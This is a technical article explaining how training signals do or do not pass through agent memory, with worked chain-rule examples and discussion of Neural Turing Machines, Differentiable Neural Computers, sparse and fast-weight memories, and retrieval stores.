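# Gradient flow through differentiable and non-differentiable memory in learned agents

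## Memory, gradients and credit assignment

In machine learning, gradient flow through memory is the passage of a training signal from a later result back through what a system stored earlier, to the parameters that determined what it stored. Learned agents are programs that take in observations and choose actions, and their way of choosing comes more from training than from hand-written rules. Many of them have a memory, but not every kind of memory lets the training signal through. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) described a network that stores numbers in a grid through which the signal can pass. Agents that run on a large language model often keep text notes or a database instead, and the signal cannot pass through a text file.

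Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of an assistant that debugs a large codebase over a week of sessions. Without a memory, the assistant retries on Monday the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday. A memory lets it store a line about the crash on Friday and look it up on Monday. Storing the line is a write, which changes what the memory holds, and looking it up is a read, which brings the contents back into the agent's computation. Training is difficult because the write happens on Friday, but whether it was a good one isn't known until Monday.

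### Parameters, losses and credit

An agent's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs; a large language model has billions. A loss is a number that measures how far an output is from the desired one. The derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes when only that parameter changes, and the gradient is the collection of these derivatives for all the parameters. Gradient descent, the standard training method, shifts each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on further examples.

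A parameter usually affects the loss through a chain of intermediate quantities. The chain rule gives its overall effect by multiplying the rates of change along that chain. If a small change in one quantity changes the next by three times as much, and a change in that second quantity changes the loss by twice as much, then the loss changes by six times the original amount. Backpropagation applies the rule backwards from the loss and reuses products it has already computed, which keeps the computation manageable for very large networks.

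Credit assignment means working out which earlier steps contributed to an outcome and adjusting the rules that produced them. The literature tends to stress one half or the other. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how an action influences an outcome. The online essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines it as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements". An agent learning to use memory needs both. Knowing that a note written on Friday helped on Monday doesn't improve the agent unless something also makes it more likely to write such notes. Pignatelli and colleagues also separate temporal credit, which concerns decisions spread out over time, from structural credit, which concerns the individual parameters of a network. Assigning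 credit to a memory write involves both, since the learner must find the write among many other steps and then find the parameters that produced it.

Credit assignment is harder in long runs. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a setup in which software-engineering agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments a language model processes). If the only feedback is a final verdict applied equally to every step, one wrong action at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that giving the final score to every memory write rewards irrelevant writes and penalises correct ones that happened to share a run with a bad one.

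Credit assignment in a memory system has to reach the write rule, the trained parameters that decide what the agent writes and where. Editing a stored note changes the memory's contents but not how the agent writes later notes, which depends on the write rule. Du's notation uses one symbol for the memory's contents at a given step and another for the function that updates them. In some systems a programmer writes that function by hand ("summarise every *n* turns"), so there is no trained write rule for a later outcome to adjust. In others the language model follows its prompt and decides for itself when to store something. Its parameters are then the write rule, whether or not they were trained on the results of remembering.

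### A worked example

The smallest agent that can show the mechanism has two parameters, *a* and *b*. At one step it sees the input *x* and writes *m* to memory. At a later step it reads *m* and gives an answer *y*:

$$m = a\cdot x, \qquad y = b\cdot m.$$

The input and target are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$. Initially, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, so the agent writes 0.5 to memory and outputs 0.5, for a loss of 0.125. The write rule *a* and the memory contents *m* have the same value only because the input is 1. With an input of 2, *m* would be 1.0 and *a* would still be 0.5.

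Three links connect the loss to *a*:

$$\frac{dL}{da} = \frac{dL}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dm}\cdot\frac{dm}{da} = (y-1)\cdot b\cdot x = (-0.5)(1)(1) = -0.5.$$

The minus sign means that raising *a* lowers the loss. A gradient step of size 0.2 uses the error in the later answer to adjust the earlier write, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.6. With *b* still at 1, the agent now writes 0.6 and answers 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.08.

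A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but treats its derivative as zero in the backward pass. In an example from the documentation of JAX, an automatic differentiation library, squaring 3 gives 9 with or without a stop-gradient, but the stop-gradient reduces the derivative from 6 to 0. With a stop-gradient on *m* between the write and the read, the two-parameter agent's memory still holds 0.5 and its loss is still 0.125. But the middle factor in the chain-rule product is now treated as zero, which makes the whole product zero, so gradient descent leaves *a* unchanged.

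Setting *a* to 0.6 by hand lowers the loss to 0.08 with or without the stop-gradient, so a later loss can depend on a write without training it. The zero gradient describes the training computation and doesn't show whether the write mattered. Finding that out requires changing the write and measuring the loss again, as was done here. This is a small case of what Zhang calls a restored-state comparison, which involves returning to the state just before an action, substituting a different action and comparing the outcomes.

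The stop-gradient does not affect the derivative for *b*, which is $(y-1)\cdot m = -0.25$, so training keeps raising *b*. When *b* reaches 2, the agent outputs 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the loss is zero, with *a* still at 0.5. A system can therefore learn to make good use of whatever it stores, even though outcomes never change how it writes to memory.

A gradient path is an unbroken chain of derivatives from a later loss back to the parameters that produced an earlier step. The three-link product above is a gradient path, and the stop-gradient breaks it. A credit path is any route, by derivative or by reward, through which a later outcome adjusts the rule that produced an earlier write. This broader term includes training by reward, which can make a choice more or less likely based on the score that followed it, without any derivative passing through the memory store.

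### Why a gradient can be missing

When no usable gradient gets from a later loss to a write rule, there are three possible reasons, and they call for different repairs.

The derivative may be zero or may not exist. Suppose that the memory in the example can hold only whole numbers, so the agent rounds before it writes. At *a* = 0.45 it writes 0 and answers 0, for a loss of 0.5. At *a* = 0.55 it writes 1 and answers 1, for a loss of 0. Yet at either setting a very small change in *a* doesn't change the loss, so the derivative is zero. At exactly 0.5 the stored value jumps, so there is no derivative. Choosing words for a text note raises the same problem, since there is nothing halfway between two words. The JAX documentation page *Higher-order derivatives* shows that rounding 3.2 gives an output of 3 and a derivative of 0, then presents a common workaround, the straight-through estimator.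 This rounds in the forward pass but computes the derivative as if there were no rounding, which gives 1. That is not the true derivative, because a small change in the input does not change the output by the same amount.

An instruction can also block a derivative that exists, as when the stop-gradient in the worked example discarded the value −0.5. This can be useful. The JAX page gives the example of temporal-difference learning, which trains a prediction of future reward by moving it towards a target. The target contains the next prediction, so it also depends on the parameters. If derivatives pass through the target, the update to the page's three parameters is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2). With a stop-gradient on the target, it is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2), which is the update used in temporal-difference learning. The first parameter moves in the opposite direction, so blocking a derivative can affect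 more than whether a parameter moves.

A gradient can also be missing because the write and the read happened in separate runs and nobody computed the derivative. Suppose the worked example is split over two days. On Monday a program computes *m* and saves 0.5 to a file, and on Tuesday another program loads 0.5 and answers. Mathematically, the derivative of Tuesday's loss with respect to *a* is still −0.5, and no instruction has blocked it. But Tuesday's program has only a plain number, with no record of the computation that produced it. Training by reward can leave the same gap. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a learned memory manager that credits each act of maintenance only with the reward of the current task. If tidying the memory improves the reward in the next task, the tidying gets no credit for it. According to the paper, giving the manager more information about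 the state of the memory can help its later decisions but does not supply the missing credit.

If a line of code blocks a derivative, deleting that line restores it. If the computation is split across separate runs, training requires keeping records of each run and computing the derivative across them. Neither fix helps when an operation has no useful derivative. In that case, the designer can replace the operation with a smoother one, use a substitute derivative, or train by reward. A store of text notes often needs more than one of these fixes at once, because the agent writes in discrete words and may read them in a different session.

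### Backpropagation through time

Over a long run, an agent uses the same parameters at every step and may write to memory many times before a loss arrives. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) applies the chain rule here. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which credits the procedure to Werbos (1990), explains it as unrolling the network into one copy per time step, with each copy passing its state to the next, and treating the result as a single deep network. Because the copies share parameters, the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter is a sum over every place where that parameter occurs.

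Suppose the agent writes *a* times 1 to memory at the first step and adds *a* times 0.5 to the same memory at the second. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the memory ends at 0.75, the agent answers 0.75, and the error is −0.25. The derivative with respect to *a* has one term for each write, −0.25 × 1 for the first and −0.25 × 0.5 for the second, which sum to −0.375.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the general gradient in this form. Write $h_t$ for everything the network carries forward at step *t*, memory included, $L_t$ for the loss at that step and $\theta$ for the parameters:

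$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last factor is the immediate effect of the parameters on the state at step *k*, with the earlier state held fixed. Each term measures how the parameters, acting at step *k*, affect the loss at step *t*. If the agent wrote something at step *k*, the term for *k* assigns credit to that write.

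The middle factor carries the error back in time and is a product of one factor for each step between *k* and *t*. Pascanu and colleagues show that when all of these factors stay below some bound smaller than 1, the product shrinks exponentially with the distance. At 0.9 a step, less than 0.00003 of the signal remains after a hundred steps. Products of factors larger than 1 can explode instead. A gradient path may therefore exist but carry almost no signal. Long chains also take a lot of computation, because the backward pass needs roughly as many matrix products as the forward pass. Practitioners often use truncation, which stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps but still carries the memory contents forward.

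### Two questions about the limit

In current agents, long delays separate a memory write from its use. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the value of a write at step *t* may not show until step *t* + 100 or later, after many rounds of summarising and pruning, and identifies delayed credit as the main obstacle to learned memory policies. In *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), a write may become the sole basis of an answer thousands of tokens later. Reads are easier to train because a system can often check immediately whether a retrieved memory helped. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why agents that improve their memory policies from experience mostly improve retrieval and seldom improve writing. Training in the worked example was similarly uneven, since it updated *b* but not *a*.

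One question is how far training makes memory writes serve the future. How long after a write can an outcome occur and still adjust the write rule because of that write? And if training blocks this credit, does that prevent a system from writing for its own future?

The other question is whether that limit marks the boundary of the agent. Graves and colleagues drew a dashed line between their machine and the outside world, with the memory on the machine's side. Gradients reach everything on that side, but they don't reach the debugging assistant's notes. If an agent extends only as far as credit assignment does, then a notes file is part of the assistant's surroundings when no later outcome trains the assistant to write it, no matter how much Monday's session depends on the file.

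## Neural Turing Machines, Differentiable Neural Computers and their successors

A Neural Turing Machine (NTM) pairs a neural network, the controller, with a memory of numbered slots that each hold a short row of numbers. At every step, the controller receives an input and the result of its last read, then produces an output and the settings for its next read and write. Graves and colleagues tried both a feedforward network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design, as the controller. The feedforward network has no internal memory, so it must store anything it needs much later in the slots. The LSTM has a small internal memory in addition to the slots. Their baseline was an LSTM without the slots.

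### Reading and writing at blurred addresses

To read at step *t*, the controller spreads weights $w^R_t(i)$ over the slots. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the result of the read is a weighted average of the slots' contents $M_t(i)$:

$$r_t = \sum_i w^R_t(i)\,M_t(i).$$

For a write, the controller outputs a set of write weights $w^W_t(i)$, an erase vector $e_t$ with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a_t$. The erase comes first and scales down what each slot already holds. The add then puts in new material:

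$$\tilde M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,\bigl[1 - w^W_t(i)\,e_t\bigr], \qquad M_t(i) = \tilde M_t(i) + w^W_t(i)\,a_t.$$

The multiplication works entry by entry. The erase step sets an entry to zero only if its write weight and erase value are both 1, and leaves it unchanged if either is 0.

Spreading a read over several slots makes the choice of slot differentiable. Suppose two slots hold 2 and 6. A read with weight *w* on the first and 1 − *w* on the second returns 6 − 4*w*. The derivative with respect to *w* is −4, so gradient descent can use an error in the result to determine which way to move the weight. If the controller instead reads one slot at a time, as an ordinary computer does, and picks the first when some score exceeds 0.5 and the second otherwise, the result is either 2 or 6. Its derivative with respect to the score is zero, as it was for rounding.

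The result of a single-address read has a derivative of 1 with respect to the contents of the slot that was read, so training could improve what the controller stores there but not the choice of slot.

### Choosing the slots

The controller builds its weights in four steps, in the same way for reads and writes. It begins with a content match. The controller outputs a key $k_t$, and the memory compares the key with each slot by cosine similarity, written *K*, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. A strength $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the best match dominates:

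$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(i)]\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(j)]\bigr)}.$$

Interpolation then mixes this result with the weights from the previous step, using a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$w^g_t = g_t\,w^c_t + (1-g_t)\,w_{t-1}.$$

At 0 the gate discards the content match and keeps the old position. Next comes a shift, which moves the weights along the row of slots and wraps round at the end. The controller outputs a distribution $s_t$ over the allowed moves, and

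$$\tilde w_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\,s_t(i-j).$$

An imprecise shift smears the weights. If the controller puts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on moving back, staying and moving forward, a weight of 1 on one slot becomes 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 over three slots, and the smear grows with every further step. Sharpening counteracts this by raising each weight to a power $\gamma_t \ge 1$ and rescaling:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{\tilde w_t(i)^{\gamma_t}}{\sum_j \tilde w_t(j)^{\gamma_t}}.$$

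With a power of 2, the middle weight goes from 0.8 back up to about 0.97.

Each step is smooth, so derivatives pass through the final weights to the key, strength, gate, shift and power, and from there to the controller's parameters. In an NTM, the write rule consists of the parameters that produce these settings for the write, along with those that produce the erase and add vectors.

### How credit reaches an old write

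Take the vector $a_s$ that the controller added at step *s*, and hold all weights, erase vectors and other add vectors fixed. Slot *i* received $w^W_s(i)\,a_s$. Every later write at a step *u* multiplies whatever is in the slot by $1 - w^W_u(i)\,e_u$ and then adds something that does not depend on $a_s$. A read at step *t* weights what remains by $w^R_t(i)$ and adds up the slots. The derivative of the read with respect to the old write is therefore

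$$\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial a_s} = \sum_i w^R_t(i)\; w^W_s(i) \prod_{u=s+1}^{t}\bigl(1 - w^W_u(i)\,e_u\bigr),$$

with the formula applying to each entry of the vectors separately.

Suppose a memory has two slots, and the controller writes to them with weights 0.9 and 0.1. One more write follows, with weight 0.5 on each slot and an erase value of 0.4, so each slot keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its contents. A read with weights 0.8 and 0.2 then gives

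$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.576 + 0.016 = 0.592.$$

If the derivative of the loss with respect to the read is −0.5, the derivative with respect to the added value is −0.5 × 0.592 = −0.296. The chain rule then uses this derivative to compute the gradient for the parameters that produced the value, however many steps ago that was.

The write and read weights in this formula determine whether the two operations used the same slot. A write with a small weight receives a small gradient, and a write to a slot that is never read afterward receives none by this route. The product determines how long the write stays trainable. With a factor of 0.8 per step, 11% of the gradient remains after ten further writes and about 1% after twenty. If the later writes put a weight of only 0.01 on the slot, the factor is 0.996, and 67% remains after a hundred. If they leave the slot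 alone, the factor is exactly 1 and the gradient does not shrink, however long the delay. LSTMs rely on the same principle. Graves and colleagues describe the core of an LSTM as a perfect integrator, $x(t+1) = x(t) + i(t)$, in which the old value passes to the next step unchanged.

This factor of 0.592 is also the share of the added vector that appears in the read. The read is linear in the added vector, so the stored content and the gradient shrink by the same factor. If a later write erases the slot completely, the factor is 0. Subsequent reads of the slot then cannot train the earlier write, and they should not, because none of its content remains.

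Holding the weights fixed leaves out part of the full gradient. Changing an old write also changes how well its slot matches later keys, which changes where later reads and writes land. The choice of slot also receives gradient, through the write weights. The derivative of the read with respect to the write weight on slot *i* is the read weight times the same product times $a_s - e_s M_{s-1}(i)$, the rate at which the slot's contents change as that write weight rises. If a write would put back exactly what it erased, the choice of slot receives no gradient through this term.

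### Free slots, released slots and write order

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the NTM's successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), and listed three faults in how an NTM manages its slots. An NTM has no mechanism to stop a newly written block from overlapping an old one. It also can't free used slots, so it can't reuse memory on long sequences. Finally, it preserves the order of its writes only while it writes to neighbouring slots, because a read can't follow the sequence across a jump.

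The DNC keeps a usage number between 0 and 1 for every slot. A write raises the number and a read can lower it, depending on a free gate that the controller sets:

$$u_t = \bigl(u_{t-1} + w^W_{t-1} - u_{t-1}w^W_{t-1}\bigr)\,\psi_t, \qquad \psi_t = \prod_h \bigl(1 - f^h_t\,w^{R,h}_{t-1}\bigr).$$

Here *h* runs over the read heads, each of which performs one read per step, and $f^h_t$ is the free gate of head *h*. If a slot with usage 0.5 receives a write of weight 0.8, its usage rises to 0.9. If a head also reads the slot with weight 1 and a free gate of 0.9, the usage drops to 0.09, so the slot is nearly free.

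To find a slot for new material, the DNC sorts the slots from least used to most used. A slot's allocation weight is one minus its usage, multiplied by the usages of all the slots ahead of it. Usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give allocation weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so almost everything goes to the emptiest slot. An allocation gate blends these weights with a content match, and a write gate can turn writing off. With the write gate at 0, every factor in the product above is 1, so a controller that has learned to keep the gate shut preserves its earlier writes and their credit.

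The DNC records write order in a table of links whose entry $L_t(i,j)$ is close to 1 when slot *i* was written directly after slot *j*. Each write weakens the old links of the slots it touches and adds a link from the previously written slot. Multiplying the previous read weights by this table moves the read forward to the slot written next, wherever it is in memory, and multiplying by the transposed table moves it backward.

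The sort in the DNC's allocation step is not differentiable everywhere. If two slots have usages of 0.50 and 0.51, the first gets an allocation weight of 0.50 and the second gets 0.245. If the first slot's usage rises to 0.52, the order flips and its weight drops abruptly to about 0.245. Graves and colleagues ignore these jumps when they compute the gradient, on the grounds that the jumps "do not seem to be relevant to learning". While the order stays the same, the allocation formula can be differentiated normally.

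Ben-Ari and Bekker (2017), in *Differentiable Memory Allocation Mechanism For Neural Computing*, replaced the sort with a smooth function. They say the DNC treats the sorting layer as an identity in the backward pass, but the DNC paper describes it differently. Their version learned a small copying task faster and more steadily. On question answering it reached the same accuracy, and each training iteration took 1.15 seconds instead of 2.02 because it didn't have to sort. The copying result is only weak evidence that the missing derivatives had harmed learning, because the smooth function also changes which slots the network writes to.

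### What the early experiments found

These experiments are about a decade old and used very small networks. With a feedforward controller, the NTM that learned to copy had about 17,000 parameters. It saw a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and had to reproduce it from memory. Graves and colleagues trained it on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors and tested it on sequences of up to 120. It made very few mistakes up to length 50. At length 120 it duplicated one vector, which shifted every later vector back by one place. The LSTM baseline was almost perfect up to length 20, but its accuracy fell quickly on longer sequences.

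The network's memory use explained the difference. It wrote each vector to the next slot, jumped back to the start, and read the slots in the same order. This procedure is the same for any sequence that fits in the 128 slots. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, later trained the original design well enough that only 36 of 10,000 test sequences of length 120 contained an error, and none had more than one wrong bit.

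In a recall task, the networks received a list of two to six items, then one of those items again, and had to produce the item that had followed it in the list. The NTM reached nearly zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. With a feedforward controller, the NTM was still nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest it had trained on. The NTM's advantage was much smaller on a task that required keeping running statistics of a bit sequence, and its predictions there never quite became optimal.

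Graves and colleagues trained the DNC on randomly generated graphs, which are networks of labelled points and connections, and then tested it, without retraining, on a map of the London Underground. The DNC received the connections one at a time in random order, then answered questions about them. It followed seven-step routes with 98.8% accuracy, but found a shortest path in only 55.3% of the four-step cases. On an invented family tree, it identified four-step relations such as "maternal great uncle" with 81.8% accuracy. The best LSTM from an extensive search never finished the first training stage of the route-following task, and averaged 37% accuracy after almost two million examples.

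The researchers tested question answering on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of synthetic question about very short stories, with 10,000 training examples of each kind. A single DNC trained on all 20 kinds had an average error of 3.8%, with an error above 5% on two kinds. The best earlier network trained in the same way had an average error of 7.5% and exceeded 5% on six kinds. The 3.8% came from the best of 20 training runs, which they chose by validation score. The mean error across all 20 runs was much higher, at 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points.

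The DNC's block puzzle is the experiment most relevant to writing to memory for future use. The puzzle used a three-by-three grid with up to six numbered blocks. The agent first received up to ten goals, each a list of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and could not move anything until a cue named the goal to carry out. Wayne and Graves (2016) explain in *Differentiable neural computers* that nobody showed the agent the right moves. Its reward was mainly the number of conditions met, minus a small penalty for invalid moves.

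In this case, gradients still flowed through the memory even though the agent was trained by reward. The method did not need derivatives through the blocks on the board, but it did need the derivative of each action's log-probability with respect to the agent's parameters. That probability depends on what the agent read from memory, which depends on what it wrote earlier. Graves and colleagues computed this derivative by backpropagation through time, which carried credit back through memory to the step at which the agent stored the goal.

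They then used a simple classifier to predict the agent's first move from its memory contents just after it stored a goal, sometimes about 60 steps before it could move. The classifier was 89% accurate, compared with 17% for guessing from how common each move was. They concluded that the agent had made a plan and stored it in advance. The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for this, because the goal's conditions also help predict the first move. A classifier given the raw conditions and the starting board would have been a stronger baseline. Even so, during the instructions the agent stored information that became useful only much later, and its training could reward it for doing so.

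### Difficulties in training

These networks were hard to train even though gradients could flow through their memory. Aleš attributes this to their depth when unrolled over a sequence. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) found that in several public implementations of the NTM, gradients became invalid numbers during training, which ended the run. Changing the memory's initial contents and the controller's interface made training more reliable. Graves and colleagues had clipped each component of the gradient to the range from −10 to 10, which prevents very large values but does not help with very small ones. The DNC needed a curriculum of gradually harder problems on every task except bAbI.

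Some of the trouble came from the memory operations. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, examined trained DNCs and found that a content match compares the key with everything in a slot, including the part the network has to retrieve, which makes the match noisy. They let the controller mask out that part. A mask value close to zero can also block the gradient to whatever it hides, so they kept every mask value above 0.1. They also found that the links between slots blurred a little more with each step a read followed, and in one of their runs the network had almost stopped using them.

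They also found that releasing a slot lowered its usage number but left its contents in place, where a later search could find them. Their fix multiplies the contents by the same factor $\psi_t$ that lowers the usage. This adds a factor of $\psi_u(i)$ to the product in the credit formula at every step, so releasing a slot removes the old write's credit along with its contents. With the mask and this fix, the mean error on bAbI was 9.5%, down from 16.9% for their own version of the DNC, and the results varied less from run to run.

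### The cost of remembering every past state

Backpropagation through time also requires the contents of memory at each past step. The derivative of a read with respect to its weight on slot *i* is the content of that slot when it was read, which a later write may have changed. A straightforward implementation therefore stores a full copy of the memory for every step. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) found that an NTM used about 30 MiB of storage over a 100-step sequence with 64 slots, and 29 GiB with 64,000 slots.

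Sparse Access Memory (SAM) reduces memory use and computation by accessing only a few slots at a time. A read uses the slots that best match the key, typically four or eight. A write goes to the slots of the previous read, the slot that has gone longest without use, or a mixture of these. Because each step changes only a few slots, the program keeps one copy of the memory and a list of changes. The backward pass undoes these changes one step at a time, restoring each past state when it is needed to compute the derivative. With 64,000 slots, this cut memory use from 29 GiB to 7.8 MiB. With a million slots, one forward and backward pass took 7 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the NTM.

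The saving comes from giving up some of the gradient. A slot outside the selected few has a read weight of exactly zero, so a write stored only there receives no gradient from that read, even if reading it would have helped. The index that searches for the best matches has no gradient either, because its function is fixed. The weights within the selected slots are still smooth and trainable. SAM learned the copying task about as fast as a dense version, and learned the recall and sorting tasks faster.

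Sparse writes also change how long credit lasts. SAM adds to recently read slots without erasing them and completely clears only the least recently used slot, so each factor in the product is either 1 or 0. A write keeps its full credit through the memory until its slot is cleared, whereas in an NTM every partial erase reduces that credit. In the largest tests, SAM had two million slots, far more than it could use up in a few thousand steps. Rae and colleagues trained it without truncation on recall sequences of more than 4,000 steps, and after training on lengths up to 10,000, it could handle sequences of 200,000.

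They also built a sparse DNC and, to keep the program simple, passed no gradients through its table of links. It failed only one of the 20 kinds of bAbI question, the best result they knew of at the time. The network evidently did well without that part of the gradient, but the omission may matter less on bAbI, which depends less on write order than copying does.

The *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016) gives each memory slot a trainable address vector, whereas an NTM treats its slots as evenly spaced along a line. It also tends to reuse the least recently used slots.

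### Memories held in fast-changing weights

More recent designs replace the table of slots with a small neural network and store information in its weights, which keep changing while the model reads its input. *Titans* (2025) describes a family of such models. An attention module with a limited window handles the most recent part of the input, and the small network stores older material. A further set of trained parameters, the same for every input, stores knowledge about the task.

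The small network stores associations between keys and values. For each new input, the model measures how badly the memory predicts the value from the key, then takes a gradient step on the memory's weights to reduce that error. *Titans* uses this gradient as a measure of surprise, so unexpected inputs change the memory more. Momentum carries part of earlier surprises into later updates, and weight decay gradually removes old contents.

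For a memory that is a single matrix *M*, with squared error and a step size η, the update without momentum or decay is

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \eta\,(M_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top} = M_{t-1}\bigl(I - \eta\,k_t k_t^{\top}\bigr) + \eta\,v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

Rearranged like this, the gradient step is an erase followed by an add, much as in an NTM. With keys of length 1 and a step size of 0.8, a second write under the same key keeps 0.2 of what the memory held under it. A second write under an orthogonal key leaves the earlier association intact. Weight decay shrinks every association regardless of key, and at 1% per update it leaves 37% after a hundred updates. The memory in *Titans* is a deeper network, so its gradient step splits into an erase and an add only approximately.

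Such a system uses two gradients. The inner gradient writes to the memory by changing its weights, which are the memory's contents even though they look like parameters. Only the outer gradient, which comes from the model's final loss, trains the write rule. This rule consists of the slower-changing parameters that turn an input into a key and a value and set the step size and decay.

A memory *W* that holds a single number shows the difference. *W* starts at 0, its key is always 1, and the step size is 0.8. The value to store is *a* times the input, with *a* = 0.5 and an input of 1. The inner update, which uses no information about the later answer, moves *W* from 0 to 0.4 and cuts the inner loss from 0.125 to 0.005. If *W* is later read out as the answer and the correct answer is 1, the outer loss is ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18. Its derivative is −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48 with respect to *a* and −0.6 ×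 0.5 = −0.3 with respect to the step size, so gradient descent raises both.

Test-time training updates a model's weights on the input it is currently processing. In the end-to-end form, the outer gradient passes back through the inner updates and can also train the memory's initial weights. In the example, the derivative with respect to the initial value of *W* is −0.6 × 0.2 = −0.12. The backward pass has to differentiate the inner gradient computations and needs the memory's weights at each step, so the storage problem that SAM addressed recurs. A stop-gradient around the inner updates would keep the later error from adjusting *a* or the step size.

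The write rule is fixed once outer training ends. A deployed model of this kind still changes its weights with every input, but later outcomes no longer affect how it writes, so "learning at test time" does not include learning to write better.

*ATLAS* (2025) keeps the general scheme but measures surprise over a stretch of context rather than only the current input, because something worth remembering may not stay surprising from one word to the next. Independent checks of this line of work have been difficult. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, notes that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified.

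*ATLAS* also prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training", because what the memory has learned typically doesn't carry over once it is cleared for a new, independent context. The NTM experiments likewise reset the memory at the start of every sequence. In both cases a write can't affect anything after the reset, so no later outcome can be credited to it. The debugging assistant's notes, however, are still available on Monday, so they can affect later outcomes.

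## Retrieval stores and the points where the gradient stops

The debugging assistant keeps its notes in a retrieval store, a collection of text that a program searches by meaning. No gradient flows through such a store from Monday's answer back to the rule that produced Friday's note. However, several operations in between are differentiable, and designs differ in how many of those operations they backpropagate through during training.

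### One note, from Friday to Monday

On Friday the language model writes a note about the crash, one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random. Suppose "crashes" has a probability of 0.72, and the program picks it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.72. If the number is 0.5, raising the probability to 0.73 doesn't change the note. The probabilities have derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, but the chosen token, like a rounded number, has no useful derivative. Training by reward uses the derivative of the whole note's log-probability instead.

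The program saves the note to a file, and a separate run loads it on Monday. This breaks the gradient path, as in the two-day version of the worked example. Keeping a record of Friday's computation would not be enough to restore the path, because the gradient would still stop at the sampled tokens.

An encoder makes the note searchable by turning it into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The embedding $d_i$ of note *i* is a smooth function of the encoder's parameters, so it has a derivative with respect to them. Often the program doesn't compute this derivative because it ran the encoder once and kept only the numbers. In other systems, the training code deliberately holds the encoder fixed.

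An encoder turns the current question into an embedding $q$. Because this happens in the same run as the answer, its derivative is the easiest to compute. If the agent first writes a search query, however, it samples the words, and the gradient stops at the sampling step. The program then scores each note, often by the inner product $s_i = q^\top d_i$, where $d_i$ is the note's embedding. The derivative of the score is $d_i$ with respect to $q$, and $q$ with respect to $d_i$.

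Next, the program keeps the *k* notes with the highest scores. If three notes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and *k* is 2, raising the last score to 0.6 does not change the selection, but raising it past 0.7 replaces the second note with the third. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues, 2026) describes this selection as piecewise constant, with derivatives that are either zero or undefined.

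Finally, the program pastes the selected notes into the model's context, the text the model answers from. The model turns each token into a vector and computes smoothly from there, so a loss on the answer has derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Training can use them to make the model better at reading notes, much as it raised *b* in the two-parameter agent. But the gradient can't go back past the pasted words. The scores don't give it another path, because the program used them only to choose notes, and a pasted note has the same effect on the answer whether it scored 0.7 or 0.9.

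### What training reaches in different designs

A store can help a great deal without being trained. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the kNN language model, in which an already trained language model reads a body of text once and stores a key and a value for every token. The key is a vector the model computed from the preceding text, and the value is the token itself. To make a prediction, the program finds the stored keys nearest to the current vector, weights their tokens by distance, and blends the resulting prediction with the model's own. The researchers tuned the proportions of the blend on held-out text and trained nothing else.

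On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store built from 3 billion reached 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. Ordinary next-token training evidently produced good keys, even though no loss measured how well they worked as keys.

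In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) trained a model together with its store. The model reads a long document in pieces of 512 tokens. One of its layers saves its attention keys and values, the vectors that later tokens match against and read from. Each token in a later piece can retrieve the 32 best matches. The loss trains the queries and a gate that mixes the retrieved material with attention to nearby text, but no gradient enters the saved vectors. Derivatives for these vectors exist, but computing them would require recalculating every saved key and value with the current parameters at each training step. Wu and colleagues consider avoiding this critical to scaling. With 8,192 saved entries, perplexity on long web documents fell from 17.20 to 14.42.

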